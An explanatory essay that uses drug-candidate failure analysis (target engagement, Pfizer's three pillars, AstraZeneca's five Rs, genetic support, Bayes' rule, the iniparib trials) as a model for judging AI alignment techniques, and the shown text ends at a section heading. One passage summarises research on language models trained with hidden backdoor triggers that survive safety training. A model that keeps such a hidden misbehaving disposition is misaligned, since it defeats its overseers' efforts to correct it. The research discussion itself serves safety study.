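# Failed drug candidates and invalidated targets as a model for judging alignment techniques

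## Drug candidates, targets and alignment techniques: the terms of the comparison

A drug candidate is a substance that researchers are testing as a possible medicine. Most candidates fail, and researchers then have to decide what went wrong. An article in ProMarket, an economics outlet, reduces the possible causes to a wrong molecule or a wrong "biological bet" behind it. If the molecule was wrong, the company can build a better one and try again, but if the bet was wrong, the company should stop, and its competitors probably should too.

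The same uncertainty arises in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. When a safety technique fails a test, the idea behind it may be wrong, the version tested may have been badly built, or the test may have been unable to detect success. Drug researchers have long experience in separating these cases, and parts of their practice may carry over to AI safety. Nobody appears to have published the comparison in full, so the pairing of terms that follows is a proposal.

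### The claims behind a drug

Statins, the common cholesterol-lowering pills, illustrate how much has to go right. The patient swallows the pill, and the substance in it travels to the liver. There it binds to HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme that liver cells need for making cholesterol, and the enzyme slows down. Short of cholesterol, the liver draws more of it out of the blood. Fatty deposits in the arteries grow more slowly, the patient's risk of a heart attack falls, and the side effects are mild enough to put up with. In general form, anyone who develops a drug is betting on five claims:

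1. The compound reaches the tissue where it has to act.
2. It binds the target.
3. The binding changes the target's activity.
4. That change alters the disease.
5. The patient benefits, without undue harm.

A break anywhere in this chain can look the same from the far end, where the patients simply do not get better.

A compound is a particular substance that chemists built to act on a target, which is the molecule or process in the body that they want to change. Atorvastatin is a compound, and its target is HMG-CoA reductase. Simvastatin and rosuvastatin are different compounds with the same target, so a bad result for one compound need not be a bad result for the target.

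The target hypothesis is the claim that changing a given target will help patients with a given disease. For statins, the hypothesis is that slowing HMG-CoA reductase prevents heart attacks in people with high LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. Buniello, Suveges and colleagues (2024) describe their public database of links between targets and diseases in *Open Targets Platform*. They write of therapeutic hypotheses and treat the direction of the change as essential. Patients may benefit from an inhibitor, a compound that reduces a protein's activity, if lower activity protects people from the disease, but an agonist, which increases activity, is more likely to help if higher activity is protective. The claim that "this protein has something to do with the disease" gives no direction, and it is hard to see what trial could refute it.

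Target validation means gathering evidence for the hypothesis from genetics, animals, cells or earlier drugs. For example, people who inherit a weakened copy of the gene PCSK9 have low LDL cholesterol and few heart attacks, which encouraged companies to build drugs against the PCSK9 protein. The evidence is usually weaker than the word "validation" suggests. By the standard in *In silico prediction of novel therapeutic targets using gene–disease association data*, validation is complete only when a drug proves effective and safe enough for patients to use. An invalidated target is one whose hypothesis researchers have refuted for a stated disease and a stated group of patients. Both must be stated because changing a target that is useless in advanced disease might still help people who have no symptoms yet.

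### Engagement

Target engagement is measured proof that the compound reached its target and changed it enough. For a drug that acts in the brain, a PET scan, which follows a radioactive tracer, can measure how much of the target the drug occupies. Zhu (2021), in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, divides target engagement into three requirements: enough free drug must be present at the site of action for long enough, the drug must bind the target fully, and the binding must alter what the target does.

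How much is enough depends in part on simple arithmetic. Chemists express the strength of binding as a dissociation constant, *K*<sub>D</sub>. St John-Campbell and Bhalay (2025), in *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery*, define it as the concentration at which the compound occupies half of the binding sites. In the simplest case, with one molecule of compound to each site, the occupied share at a free concentration *C* is

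*C* / (*C* + *K*<sub>D</sub>).

At a concentration of nine times *K*<sub>D</sub>, the compound occupies 90 per cent of its target's binding sites. If only a hundredth of that concentration reaches the patient's tissue, it occupies about 8 per cent. A compound that binds most of its target in a test tube can therefore bind very little of it in a patient, and a trial at that dose may produce a false negative.

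St John-Campbell and Bhalay also caution that isolated proteins are a poor guide to living cells, where the compound may first have to cross a membrane and can then meet many other molecules. They use "engagement" to mean binding alone and leave the effect on the target's function to separate tests. A broader sense that includes this effect is more useful for interpreting a failed trial, because a trial of a compound that binds its target without changing the target's function doesn't test the target hypothesis.

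A drug that engages its target well may still not have the intended effects. Zhu, who works for the drug company Astellas, says that proof of pharmacological activity does not necessarily predict benefit to patients.

### Side effects, stand-ins and controls

An off-target effect is any effect a compound has other than through its intended target. The hay-fever drug terfenadine blocked histamine receptors, as intended, but it could also block a potassium channel in the heart and set off dangerous rhythms. Harm of this sort counts against the compound. Fexofenadine, a close chemical relative of terfenadine, relieves hay fever without the same danger to the heart. Harm from changing the target itself is more serious for the hypothesis, because other compounds that change the target in the same way are likely to cause it too.

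Measuring a drug's effect on heart attacks takes years, so researchers often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as LDL cholesterol that stands in for the outcome that matters. The *Glossary* (2016) from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describes that outcome as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives".

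Surrogates can mislead badly. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, encainide, flecainide and ethmozine substantially lowered the rate of premature heartbeats but markedly increased deaths, as the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) reports. Suppressing the beats had seemed reasonable because patients who have more than ten an hour after a heart attack run a higher risk of sudden death. The fall in premature beats was good evidence that the drugs were acting on the heart, but very bad evidence that they would keep patients alive. A sound measure of biological activity can be worthless as a surrogate, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

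A positive control is a treatment that earlier trials have shown to work, and researchers include it to check that their own trial can detect an effective one. In a trial of a new antidepressant, they might give one group the new drug, another a placebo and a third an established antidepressant. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that when a drug does no better than placebo, either the drug is ineffective or the trial could not have told an effective drug from a placebo. If the established antidepressant beats the placebo and the new one does not, the new drug is probably ineffective. If neither beats the placebo, the trial does not show whether the new drug works.

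The FDA lists depression, anxiety and dementia among the conditions in which well-run trials do not regularly find a difference between placebo and drugs that work. A drug's effect can be hidden when patients skip doses, take other medicines, recover on their own, or turn out not to have the disease.

### What the three trial phases test

After laboratory and animal work, a candidate goes through three phases of trials in people before approval. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, many of them healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers study how the drug behaves in the body, how much people tolerate and what acute side effects it has. Developers can also measure target engagement at this stage, and Zhu urges them to do so before going further.

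Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred people with the disease and lasts from a few months to two years. Researchers study efficacy and side effects, though the FDA cautions that these trials are too small to show whether the drug is beneficial. The results are used to design phase 3, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. In phase 3, the drug has to show a benefit in a specific population, and side effects that are rare or slow to appear are most likely to be detected. The share of candidates that drop out at a given stage is its attrition rate. If 70 of 100 candidates stop in phase 2, the attrition rate for that phase is 70 per cent.

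A drug can go through this sequence without anyone checking whether it engages its target. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, a review of Alzheimer's drugs, describes the worst possible result of a phase 3 trial as one in which patients don't benefit and the mechanism isn't clearly tested either, because nobody measured engagement.

A clear clinical result can leave open why a drug failed, as it did in the lung cancer trial INTR@PID Lung 037. The trial compared pembrolizumab, an established immunotherapy, with bintrafusp alfa in 304 patients. Bintrafusp alfa blocks PD-L1, a protein that shields tumours from immune cells, and also traps TGF-β, a signalling protein that can keep immune cells out of a tumour. It proved no better than pembrolizumab and caused more severe side effects, and the trial stopped early for futility. *Computer-Aided Drug Design for Immunosuppressive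 Tumor Microenvironment Reprogramming* lists several possible explanations. Blocking TGF-β may add little, which would count against the target hypothesis. Too few of the patients may have had tumours in which TGF-β was keeping immune cells out, in which case a narrower form of the hypothesis could still hold. Or toxicity may have cancelled a real benefit, and a less toxic compound might succeed.

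### Alignment techniques and the matching chain

Modern AI systems such as language models are large neural networks that learn their behaviour from data. Because nobody writes that behaviour as a set of rules, nobody can make a system safe just by editing rules. Alignment researchers look for other ways to do so, and an alignment technique is one concrete method as its developers implemented and tested it. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, review seven families of techniques and explain the rationale for each. They examine which techniques would fail under the same conditions, rather than what one failure implies about the idea behind a technique.

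The most widely used alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In representation engineering, researchers give a model material related to a concept such as honesty, record the network's internal activity and look for a pattern that correlates with the concept. They then strengthen or weaken that pattern to steer the model's behaviour.

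Each technique rests on an approach, the claim that changing a certain property of an AI system, or of its supervision, will make the system safer. The technique corresponds to the compound and the approach to the target hypothesis. For representation engineering, the chain of claims would have four steps. First, applying the technique actually strengthens the honesty pattern when the model answers. Second, the model's internal handling of honesty changes as the researchers intended. Third, that change makes the model deceive people less. Fourth, the system is safer in use, with real users and unforeseen requests, and keeps enough performance that its owners don't switch the technique off. Dung and Mai call what developers give up to make a system safe a "safety tax", which corresponds roughly to a drug's side effects.

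| Drug | Alignment technique | Evidence that bears on the link |
|---|---|---|
| The compound reaches the tissue | Developers apply the technique as designed | Drug levels in the body; records of training or intervention |
| The compound binds the target and changes its activity | The technique changes the intended property | Target engagement; engagement check |
| The change alters the disease | The change alters behaviour | Clinical or surrogate endpoints; behavioural tests |
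| The patient benefits without undue harm | The system is safer in use at a tolerable cost | Phase 3 trials; experience in deployment |

An engagement check tests whether a technique changed the intended property, separately from whether safety improved. The other drug terms also have rough counterparts. A score on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is a surrogate endpoint for behaviour in use. If a steering method makes a model more honest but worse at arithmetic, the drop in arithmetic is an off-target effect. A positive control could be a model in which researchers have planted a flaw, together with a method they already know will remove it. If their test shows no improvement after the flaw is removed, the test needs repair.

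### Where the pairing is loose

The table gives binding and activity a single row because AI has no obvious equivalent of a molecule that attaches to its target and does nothing. The comparison fits less well for the target itself, even leaving aside the deeper differences between a human body and a trained network. A drug team can choose a bad target, but it rarely has to doubt that the target exists. Chemists can isolate and weigh the enzyme HMG-CoA reductase, for example. An internal pattern for honesty may not exist in any stable form, which Dung and Mai name as a way representation engineering could fail.

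Often nobody has stated an alignment approach precisely enough to identify its target. Dung and Mai note that critics describe alignment research as short of established theories, methods and concepts, and RLHF is a fair example. In their account, RLHF is meant to shift a model towards safer outputs by consistently rewarding harmless behaviour. The property that RLHF changes could then be the model's outputs in training or a lasting disposition that also governs its behaviour elsewhere.

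How to read an alignment technique's failure depends on what its target was. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Further training on well-behaved examples, RLHF and adversarial training (practice on inputs that provoke bad behaviour) could all fail to remove it. If the target was behaviour in training, the techniques may well have engaged it, and the result counts against the idea that good behaviour in training is enough. If the target was the underlying disposition, the techniques never engaged it, and the idea that changing the disposition would make the model safer remains untested. Because the experiment is the same in both cases, only stating the target beforehand could settle which reading applies.

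Some approaches are less vague. AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, rests on the assumption that it is easier to argue for a truth than for a falsehood. Researchers can test this assumption on human judges without first choosing which version of debate to build.

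## How drug companies work out why a candidate failed

In 2012, Pfizer researchers published a review of 44 of the company's drug programmes that had reached a decision in phase 2. Most of the failures were due to lack of efficacy. In 43 per cent of cases, though, the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the drug's mechanism (how it was meant to act on the disease), so Pfizer still did not know whether its ideas about the disease were wrong.

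### Pfizer's three pillars

The reviewers found that three kinds of evidence were associated with survival in phase 2, which they called the "three pillars of survival". The pillars are exposure, binding and a change in the target's activity, the same three requirements that Zhu sets for target engagement. Zhu's article reports that ten of the 44 programmes in the Pfizer review advanced to phase 3. Eight of the 14 programmes with evidence for all three pillars advanced, and none of the 12 with no evidence or only partial evidence did. That leaves 18 programmes, of which two advanced.

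Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If eight successes were assigned at random among the 26 programmes in the two groups, all eight would land in the first group about twice in a thousand tries. But the gap doesn't prove that measuring engagement improves a drug's prospects. Teams working on better-understood diseases are likely to have both a good way of measuring engagement and a good target. A team that measures carefully may also do everything else carefully.

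The six programmes that had all three pillars and still did not advance are the most useful for judging targets, because their compounds had done what they were designed to do. Those failures were evidence against the target hypothesis, unless Pfizer stopped the programmes for safety or commercial reasons, which Zhu's counts don't separate out. The group with missing pillars had twice as many failures, but they were much weaker evidence.

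### Reading a failure one step at a time

Suppose a new drug for a brain disease fails in phase 2. The team first has to find out whether enough of it got into the brain. Researchers can't directly measure drug concentrations in a living patient's brain, so they often sample the cerebrospinal fluid, or rely on blood levels if the molecule crosses into the brain passively. If too little arrived, the team has learned about the compound or its dose but not about the target, so a higher dose or a different molecule might still work.

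If enough of the compound reached the target but did not bind, the compound is again at fault. The same is usually true if it bound but did not change the target's activity. To test for that change, the third pillar, Zhu suggests short placebo-controlled studies, typically 10 to 14 days long, that use cognitive tests or recordings of the brain's electrical activity. He wants the team to set in advance the smallest effect that would count as a positive result, because otherwise a team eager to continue can call almost any change in the recordings a success.

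If the drug passed all three tests and patients still did not improve, the target hypothesis is in doubt. One possible reason for the failure is redundancy. Biological systems often have several routes to the same result, and Zhu notes that this can weaken the effect of a drug that hits a single target very precisely. A better compound for the same target would have the same problem. The conclusion applies only to the disease, patients, dose and length of treatment tested, and only if the trial could have detected a benefit.

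That last condition is often not met in Zhu's field, the treatment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia. He cites a review of 87 trials of add-on drugs, in which only 10 trials required patients to have an objectively measured cognitive deficit. The others could enrol people with little or nothing to improve. In several studies, about a third of patients were no longer taking their medicine as prescribed after six months, and about half had stopped treatment within a year. A drug may therefore engage its target very well in a supervised phase 1 study but barely engage it in phase 2, because patients aren't taking it.

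Evidence for one step is easy to mistake for evidence for the step before or after it. *Network Pharmacology-Guided Phytochemical Polypharmacology*, a review of plant-derived compounds, warns that a high concentration in tissue does not establish that a compound engaged its target. A change in a signalling pathway after dosing also does not show that the compound acted directly on the predicted target, since it could have reached the pathway by another route. Developers took the cancer drug iniparib into late trials because they believed it acted on a particular target, but it turned out not to.

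One safeguard is to score the target and the compound separately. *Mechanism-Matched Pharmacology of Resistance in EGFR-Mutant NSCLC*, a review of lung cancer treatments, grades the evidence for each target from A to D. It then judges the pharmacology on five other criteria, including engagement and exposure. A compound's results on these criteria do not change the target's grade, so a target can have an A grade but no usable drug, or excellent compounds but no evidence in humans.

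CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment, shows that working out why a candidate failed can save it. Doctors take a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell that kills other cells, and add a synthetic receptor that recognises a protein on the cancer. The first versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory but gave no lasting responses in patients. Teslo (2026) recounts in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* that the cells might have failed to recognise the cancer inside the body, the receptor's signal might have been too weak, or something else might have gone wrong after infusion.

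Researchers tested the engineered T cells in small trials, usually with fewer than ten patients, and took many measurements in each. They counted copies of the engineered DNA in the blood and found that the cells arrived and then quickly disappeared. Other experiments showed that the cells could recognise and kill cancer in patients, but their activity faded. Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal to keep working, and the first receptors did not supply one. In 2011 a group at the University of Pennsylvania reported on a leukaemia patient whose cells carried a receptor with the second signal built in. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months. In the later trial that supported the first approval, 82 per cent of patients went into complete remission.

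In terms of the three pillars, the early cells had reached and engaged their target but had not stayed long enough. A trial that recorded only whether the tumours came back would not have revealed this, and the researchers could reasonably have dropped the idea. Teslo chose a case that ended well, and researchers can usually think of some fixable fault after a failure. But the CAR-T diagnosis deserves more credit than most because measurements in patients supported it before the redesign succeeded.

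### AstraZeneca's five Rs

AstraZeneca's problem looked different. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, compares the company's success rates from 2005 to 2010 with those of the industry:

| Phase | AstraZeneca | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 59% | 48% |
| Phase 2 | 15% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 60% | 67% |

The high pass rate in phase 1 was part of the problem. Krol (2014), in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*, reports that the company evaluated teams by how many compounds they had in active testing. Teams therefore had a reason to advance any candidate that met minimal standards. Many of these candidates were safe enough to pass phase 1 but failed in phase 2, where efficacy began to count.

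*Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes how the company's researchers reviewed its past small-molecule projects. Paul Morgan, who headed translational safety at AstraZeneca, outlined the method in slides included in *Improving Productivity in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2015). Reviewers drafted an evaluation of each project, filled in a 200-question survey and finished the evaluation in working sessions. They asked, for example, whether the project team had preclinical evidence for the target in the intended disease and evidence of adequate binding.

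Krol reports that in 40 per cent of the projects that closed for lack of efficacy, teams had lacked either data clearly linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Even in phase 2b, the later part of phase 2, more than 40 per cent of teams reported low confidence in their targets. Of the phase 2 projects where the team reported a known genetic link between the target and the human disease, only 27 per cent failed. These answers should be treated with some caution, because a team whose drug has just failed may well misremember having doubted the target all along.

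Safety was the most common reason for closing a project, and it accounted for 62 per cent of the failures in phase 1, according to BioPharma Dive. Morgan's slides give the example of AZD3839, an experimental compound whose intended effect researchers could track by measuring a protein fragment in the blood. Laboratory and animal data suggested that it might also disturb the heart's rhythm, so the team monitored the heart closely in the first human study. The doses that produced the intended effect were too close to those that affected the heart, and AstraZeneca stopped the compound. AZD3839 counts as a failed candidate in the statistics, but its failure is almost irrelevant to judging the target, since the effect on the heart appears to have been off-target.

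The review led to a framework of five requirements, which AstraZeneca calls the five Rs:

- **Right target:** the target has a strong link to the disease.
- **Right tissue:** enough of the drug reaches the place where it must act, and the team can measure what it does there.
- **Right safety:** there is a clear margin between helpful and harmful doses.
- **Right patient:** the team has identified the people most likely to respond.
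- **Right commercial potential:** the drug would offer enough over future standard treatment for someone to pay for it.

The researchers add a sixth requirement, the right culture, because the other five do little good if a team is rewarded for carrying on regardless. "Right tissue" overlaps substantially with Pfizer's pillars, and "right target" and "right patient" together make up most of the target hypothesis. Commercial potential belongs on the list because companies also close projects for commercial reasons. Those closures should not count against a target, since they have no bearing on whether the biology was right.

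Morgan's main success story is AZD9291, a lung cancer drug. It targets EGFR, a growth-signal receptor that is mutated in some lung tumours. Earlier EGFR drugs stopped working in many tumours that acquired a further mutation, T790M, and they also blocked the normal receptor in healthy tissue. AstraZeneca wanted a compound to block the mutated forms and largely spare the normal one. An early version blocked the mutated forms but also acted strongly on the insulin receptor, which risked causing high blood sugar. By the fifth compound in Morgan's comparison, which became AZD9291, chemists had cut potency against the insulin receptor more than fiftyfold and raised potency against the doubly mutated EGFR about sixfold. Among 157 patients whose tumours tested positive for T790M, 59 per cent responded.

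In 2018 AstraZeneca reported that the framework was beginning to have an effect. The share of candidates that got from nomination to the end of phase 3 had risen from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016. (BioPharma Dive's overall figure for the earlier period is 2 per cent, but it counts drugs that reached the market.)

BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and suggests that a more telling test would be whether the framework speeds up work on novel biology. The objection seems right, and AZD9291 illustrates it. Three other drugs had acted on EGFR before AstraZeneca's chemists started, so the target hypothesis was already well supported. The chemists made a better compound for a narrower group of patients. The rise to 19 per cent is decent evidence that a company can get better at building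 compounds and at avoiding poorly supported targets, but weak evidence that anyone using the five Rs can tell a good new target from a bad one.

The comparison also has no control group. Krol notes that AstraZeneca's early pipeline shrank considerably over the same period. A company that keeps only its best projects should see its success rate rise under almost any framework.

### Why attrition rates don't identify the cause

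The industry-wide figures that Zhu cites cover 7,455 development programmes at 1,103 companies between 2006 and 2015. Only 30.7 per cent of candidates in phase 2 advanced to phase 3, the lowest rate of any phase, and 9.6 per cent of those entering phase 1 were eventually approved. The rates for psychiatry were lower, at 24 per cent and 6.2 per cent. The overall approval rate does not seem to have changed much since. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 10 per cent.

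Between 1991 and 2000, the share of failures caused by poor absorption and other problems with how the body handles a drug fell from around 40 per cent to around 10, largely because laboratory tests improved. The share caused by lack of efficacy did not fall comparably in the years that followed, and was roughly 50 to 60 per cent in phases 2 and 3 between 2008 and 2015.

Bad targets may now be the main problem, but the attrition rate alone can't establish that. At one hypothetical company, half the targets are valid, but only one compound in five engages its target. At another, one target in five is valid and half the compounds engage theirs. If target quality and compound quality are unrelated, one candidate in ten at each company combines a valid target with a compound that engages it. Both companies will report about the same attrition rate and label most of their failures "lack of efficacy",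 even though the first needs better chemistry and the second needs different targets.

Between 1996 and 2016, drug companies finished at least one project on each of 10,480 pairings of a mechanism with a disease. For 2,414 pairings, at least one drug reached an application for approval or further. The idea was presumably sound in most of these cases, yet companies discontinued 37 per cent of the completed projects on them. In 263 of these pairings, failures outnumbered successes. Anyone who looked only at the early failures could have rejected a mechanism that later produced a drug.

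The other 8,066 pairings had no success, but 6,671 of them had only one project. It would be a mistake to call all of those targets invalidated, because in many cases a company tried once, stopped for one reason or another, and no one tried again.

### Genetic support as evidence about the target

A better way to learn how much targets matter is to find evidence about the target alone and see whether it predicts success. Human genetics comes close to providing this. Inheriting a more or less active version of a gene is, in a sense, a lifelong experiment on the protein that the gene encodes. The experiment involves no compound, so problems of exposure and binding don't arise.

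Minikel and colleagues took 29,476 pairings of a target with a disease from a commercial database of drug development. They counted a pairing as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a closely similar trait, which was true of 2,166 pairings. They then calculated

relative success = (share of supported pairings that succeed) / (share of unsupported pairings that succeed).

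The ratio was 2.6 from phase 1 to launch. It was 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which are caused by changes in a single gene, and the gene responsible is usually clear.

The pattern across phases is perhaps more informative than the total. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, rebuilt the analysis with independent software and got results within 1.4 per cent of the original at every step. Their ratio is 1.08 for moving from phase 1 to phase 2, 1.59 for phase 2 to phase 3, and 1.26 for phase 3 to approval. Genetic support makes almost no difference in phase 1, when researchers mainly check whether people tolerate the compound, and the most difference in phase 2, when they first test efficacy. This is what one would expect if genetics helps identify valid targets and invalid targets cause a good share of phase 2 failures.

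The exact size of the advantage is less certain. The ratio was 2.92 when Kostiuk and colleagues replaced the commercial data with a single curated public source, but it fell to 1.52 when they pooled several public trial registries. They attribute most of the drop to broader, less precise records of which disease each drug was for.

Most programmes with genetic support still fail, even though they are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. If about 10 per cent of all clinical programmes succeed and about 7 per cent have genetic support, then roughly 23 per cent of supported programmes succeed, compared with 9 per cent of unsupported ones.

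The advantage might not hold for a team choosing a target today. Most of the genetic support in Minikel and colleagues' data was discovered after the drug programme had begun, so *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* says it is unclear how much knowing about such support in advance raises the odds of success. King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested this directly in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* and found that the association did hold prospectively for Mendelian evidence.

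A genetic link to a disease also doesn't guarantee a drug. Before 2020, genome-wide studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants that go with a disease, had tied 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Excluding genes also linked to inherited (Mendelian) forms of the disease, only one of them encodes the target of a launched drug. Of the 19 genes behind those inherited forms, four do.

Minikel and colleagues also did not account for the direction of a drug's effect. They counted a pairing as supported even if the drug lowers the activity of a protein that patients need more of. Accounting for direction might well show a larger advantage.

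### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much one failure should lower confidence in a target. The inputs below are all invented for illustration.

Suppose a team initially puts the probability that its target is valid, meaning that the target hypothesis is true, at 0.40. The trial has a 0.80 probability of success if the target is valid and the compound engages it, and 0.05 otherwise. The 0.05 allows for flukes and for drugs that work by an unintended route. Suppose the trial then fails.

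Suppose first that the team measured engagement and is certain of it. A failure then had a probability of 0.20 if the target is valid and 0.95 if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the target is valid:

(0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.65 ≈ 0.12.

Now suppose that nobody measured engagement, and the team thinks it no better than a coin toss. The probability of failure with a valid target is the average of two cases, engaged and not engaged: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575. The new probability is

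(0.40 × 0.575) / (0.40 × 0.575 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.23 / 0.80 ≈ 0.29.

The clinical result is the same in both cases, but the first team should probably look for another target, while the second has reason to try again. If the team knows for certain that the compound did not engage the target, failure was equally likely whether the target was good or bad, so the probability that the target is good stays at 0.40.

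The result also depends on the starting probability and the strength of the trial. A team with strong genetic evidence might have started at 0.70, and a failure with certain engagement would leave it at 0.33, not far below the first team's starting point of 0.40. A weak trial has much the same effect as doubtful engagement. If a good drug had only an even chance of showing its benefit, say because half the patients skipped their tablets, a failure with engagement otherwise certain would lower the probability only from 0.40 to 0.26.

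Suppose next that the coin-toss team tries a second compound, and it also fails. How much this adds to the evidence against the target depends on whether both compounds could have failed to engage it for the same reason. If they are chemically unrelated and reach the target by different routes, their engagement may be two separate coin tosses. The probability of two failures with a valid target is then 0.575 × 0.575, or about 0.33. If the second compound is a close copy of the first, one coin toss decides engagement for both. With a valid target, the probability of two failures is then 0.20 × 0.20 if both engaged and 0.95 × 0.95 if neither did, which averages to about 0.47.

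| What happened | Probability of this if the target is valid | Probability of this if it is invalid | New probability that the target is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, engagement certain | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| One failure, engagement a coin toss | 0.575 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| One failure, certainly no engagement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Two failures, a separate coin toss for each compound | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
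| Two failures, one coin toss for both compounds | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The small difference between 0.20 and 0.26 grows with every further failure. After ten failures, the probability that the target is valid is below half of one per cent if each compound has a separate coin toss. If the compounds share one toss, the probability is still about 0.25 and won't fall below that however many copies the company tests, because each new failure mostly adds to the suspicion that none of them engaged the target.

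AstraZeneca's reviewers found that back-up molecules, which companies keep in reserve in case the lead compound fails, were often only minor variations on the lead. In one project, Krol reports, seven back-ups all failed because of the same toxic effect in preclinical tests. The company learned little more from these seven failures than it would have from one.

Measuring whether the compounds engaged the target can resolve uncertainty that testing more copies can't. For the team with two failures and a shared coin toss, the probability that the target is valid is now 0.26. If a brain scan or tissue sample shows that the compounds did engage the target, that probability drops to 0.03. If it shows that they didn't, the probability returns to 0.40, where it was before either trial began.

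## Iniparib: a drug that did not act on its supposed target

Iniparib was an experimental cancer drug that its developers believed would block PARP, an enzyme that helps cells repair their DNA. After it failed a phase 3 trial in breast cancer in January 2011, companies and doctors began to lose interest in all PARP inhibitors. Within about a year, laboratory tests showed that iniparib hardly affected the enzyme. Regulators have since approved other drugs that do block PARP.

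### Why blocking PARP should kill some tumours

Poly(ADP-ribose) polymerase (PARP) is a family of enzymes. When one strand of DNA breaks, PARP-1 or PARP-2 binds to the break and builds branched chains of a small molecule there, which attract repair enzymes. If a drug blocks PARP, more of these breaks persist, and some become breaks through both strands when the cell copies its DNA. Healthy cells can repair a double-strand break by homologous recombination, which uses an intact copy of the same stretch of DNA as a template and depends on the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2.

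People who inherit a faulty copy of either BRCA gene run a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Their healthy cells still have a working copy, but their tumour cells have usually lost it. A PARP inhibitor should therefore kill the tumour and do much less harm to the rest of the body. Biologists call this synthetic lethality, meaning that a cell can survive either of two defects alone but not both together. *PARP Inhibitors Bounce Back* (Garber, 2013) recounts that two papers reported the effect in 2005. In 2009 AstraZeneca's PARP inhibitor, olaparib, gave dramatic phase 1 results in patients with BRCA mutations.

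Only a small share of breast cancers involve BRCA mutations. Some researchers suspected that other tumours had lost homologous recombination in other ways, a condition they called "BRCAness". They thought it was common in triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that most breast cancer drugs act on or through. The narrow target hypothesis was that blocking PARP helps patients whose tumours have BRCA mutations, and the broad one was that it helps patients with triple-negative breast cancer in general. The iniparib trials would have tested the broad hypothesis if iniparib had blocked PARP.

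### Two trials with opposite results

O'Shaughnessy, Osborne and colleagues (2011), in *Iniparib plus Chemotherapy in Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, randomly assigned 123 women to chemotherapy with gemcitabine and carboplatin, with or without iniparib. Tumours shrank, or stayed stable for at least six months, in 56 per cent of the iniparib group and 34 per cent of the chemotherapy-only group. Median survival was 12.3 months with iniparib and 7.7 months without. An editorial in the same journal, Carey and Sharpless's *PARP and Cancer* (2011), described the study as adding PARP inhibition to chemotherapy.

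There were reasons for caution. The doctors who judged whether tumours had grown knew which patients were getting iniparib. The researchers had not planned to analyse survival, and they did not adjust their statistics for having looked at the data several times during the trial. The iniparib group also started out slightly healthier, with 57 per cent of its patients having cancer in three or more sites, compared with 69 per cent of those on chemotherapy alone.

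The paper appeared online on 5 January 2011. On 27 January Sanofi-Aventis, which had bought iniparib's developer, announced that the phase 3 trial had failed, as reported in The Hospitalist's *Disappointing Results in Study of Iniparib for Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*. The full results are in O'Shaughnessy, Hellerstedt and colleagues (2014), *Phase III study of iniparib plus gemcitabine and carboplatin*. The design was nearly the same, with 519 patients. *Targeted Treatment of Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, a systematic review, gives the medians for both trials:

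| | Phase 2 (123 patients) | Phase 3 (519 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression or death, with and without iniparib | 5.9 and 3.6 months | 5.1 and 4.1 months |
| Hazard ratio for progression (95% confidence interval) | 0.59 (0.39–0.90) | 0.79 (0.65–0.98) |
| Median survival, with and without iniparib | 12.3 and 7.7 months | 11.8 and 11.1 months |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | 0.57 (0.36–0.90) | 0.88 (0.69–1.12) |

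A hazard ratio of 0.57 means patients on iniparib died at 57 per cent of the rate of the others. In phase 3, the difference in progression had a *P* value of 0.027. That would meet the usual threshold of 0.05, but the trial had two main outcomes, and the researchers had set stricter criteria in advance.

The two trials conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the phase 2 confidence interval for the hazard ratio for death includes the phase 3 result of 0.88. The small phase 2 trial most likely exaggerated a slight effect or found one by chance. In phase 3, patients who had already received chemotherapy for metastatic disease seemed to live longer with iniparib (hazard ratio 0.65), and The Hospitalist reports that they made up 43 per cent of the total. But this analysis was exploratory, and nothing about PARP had led anyone to expect a benefit in that group in particular.

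### The retreat from PARP inhibitors

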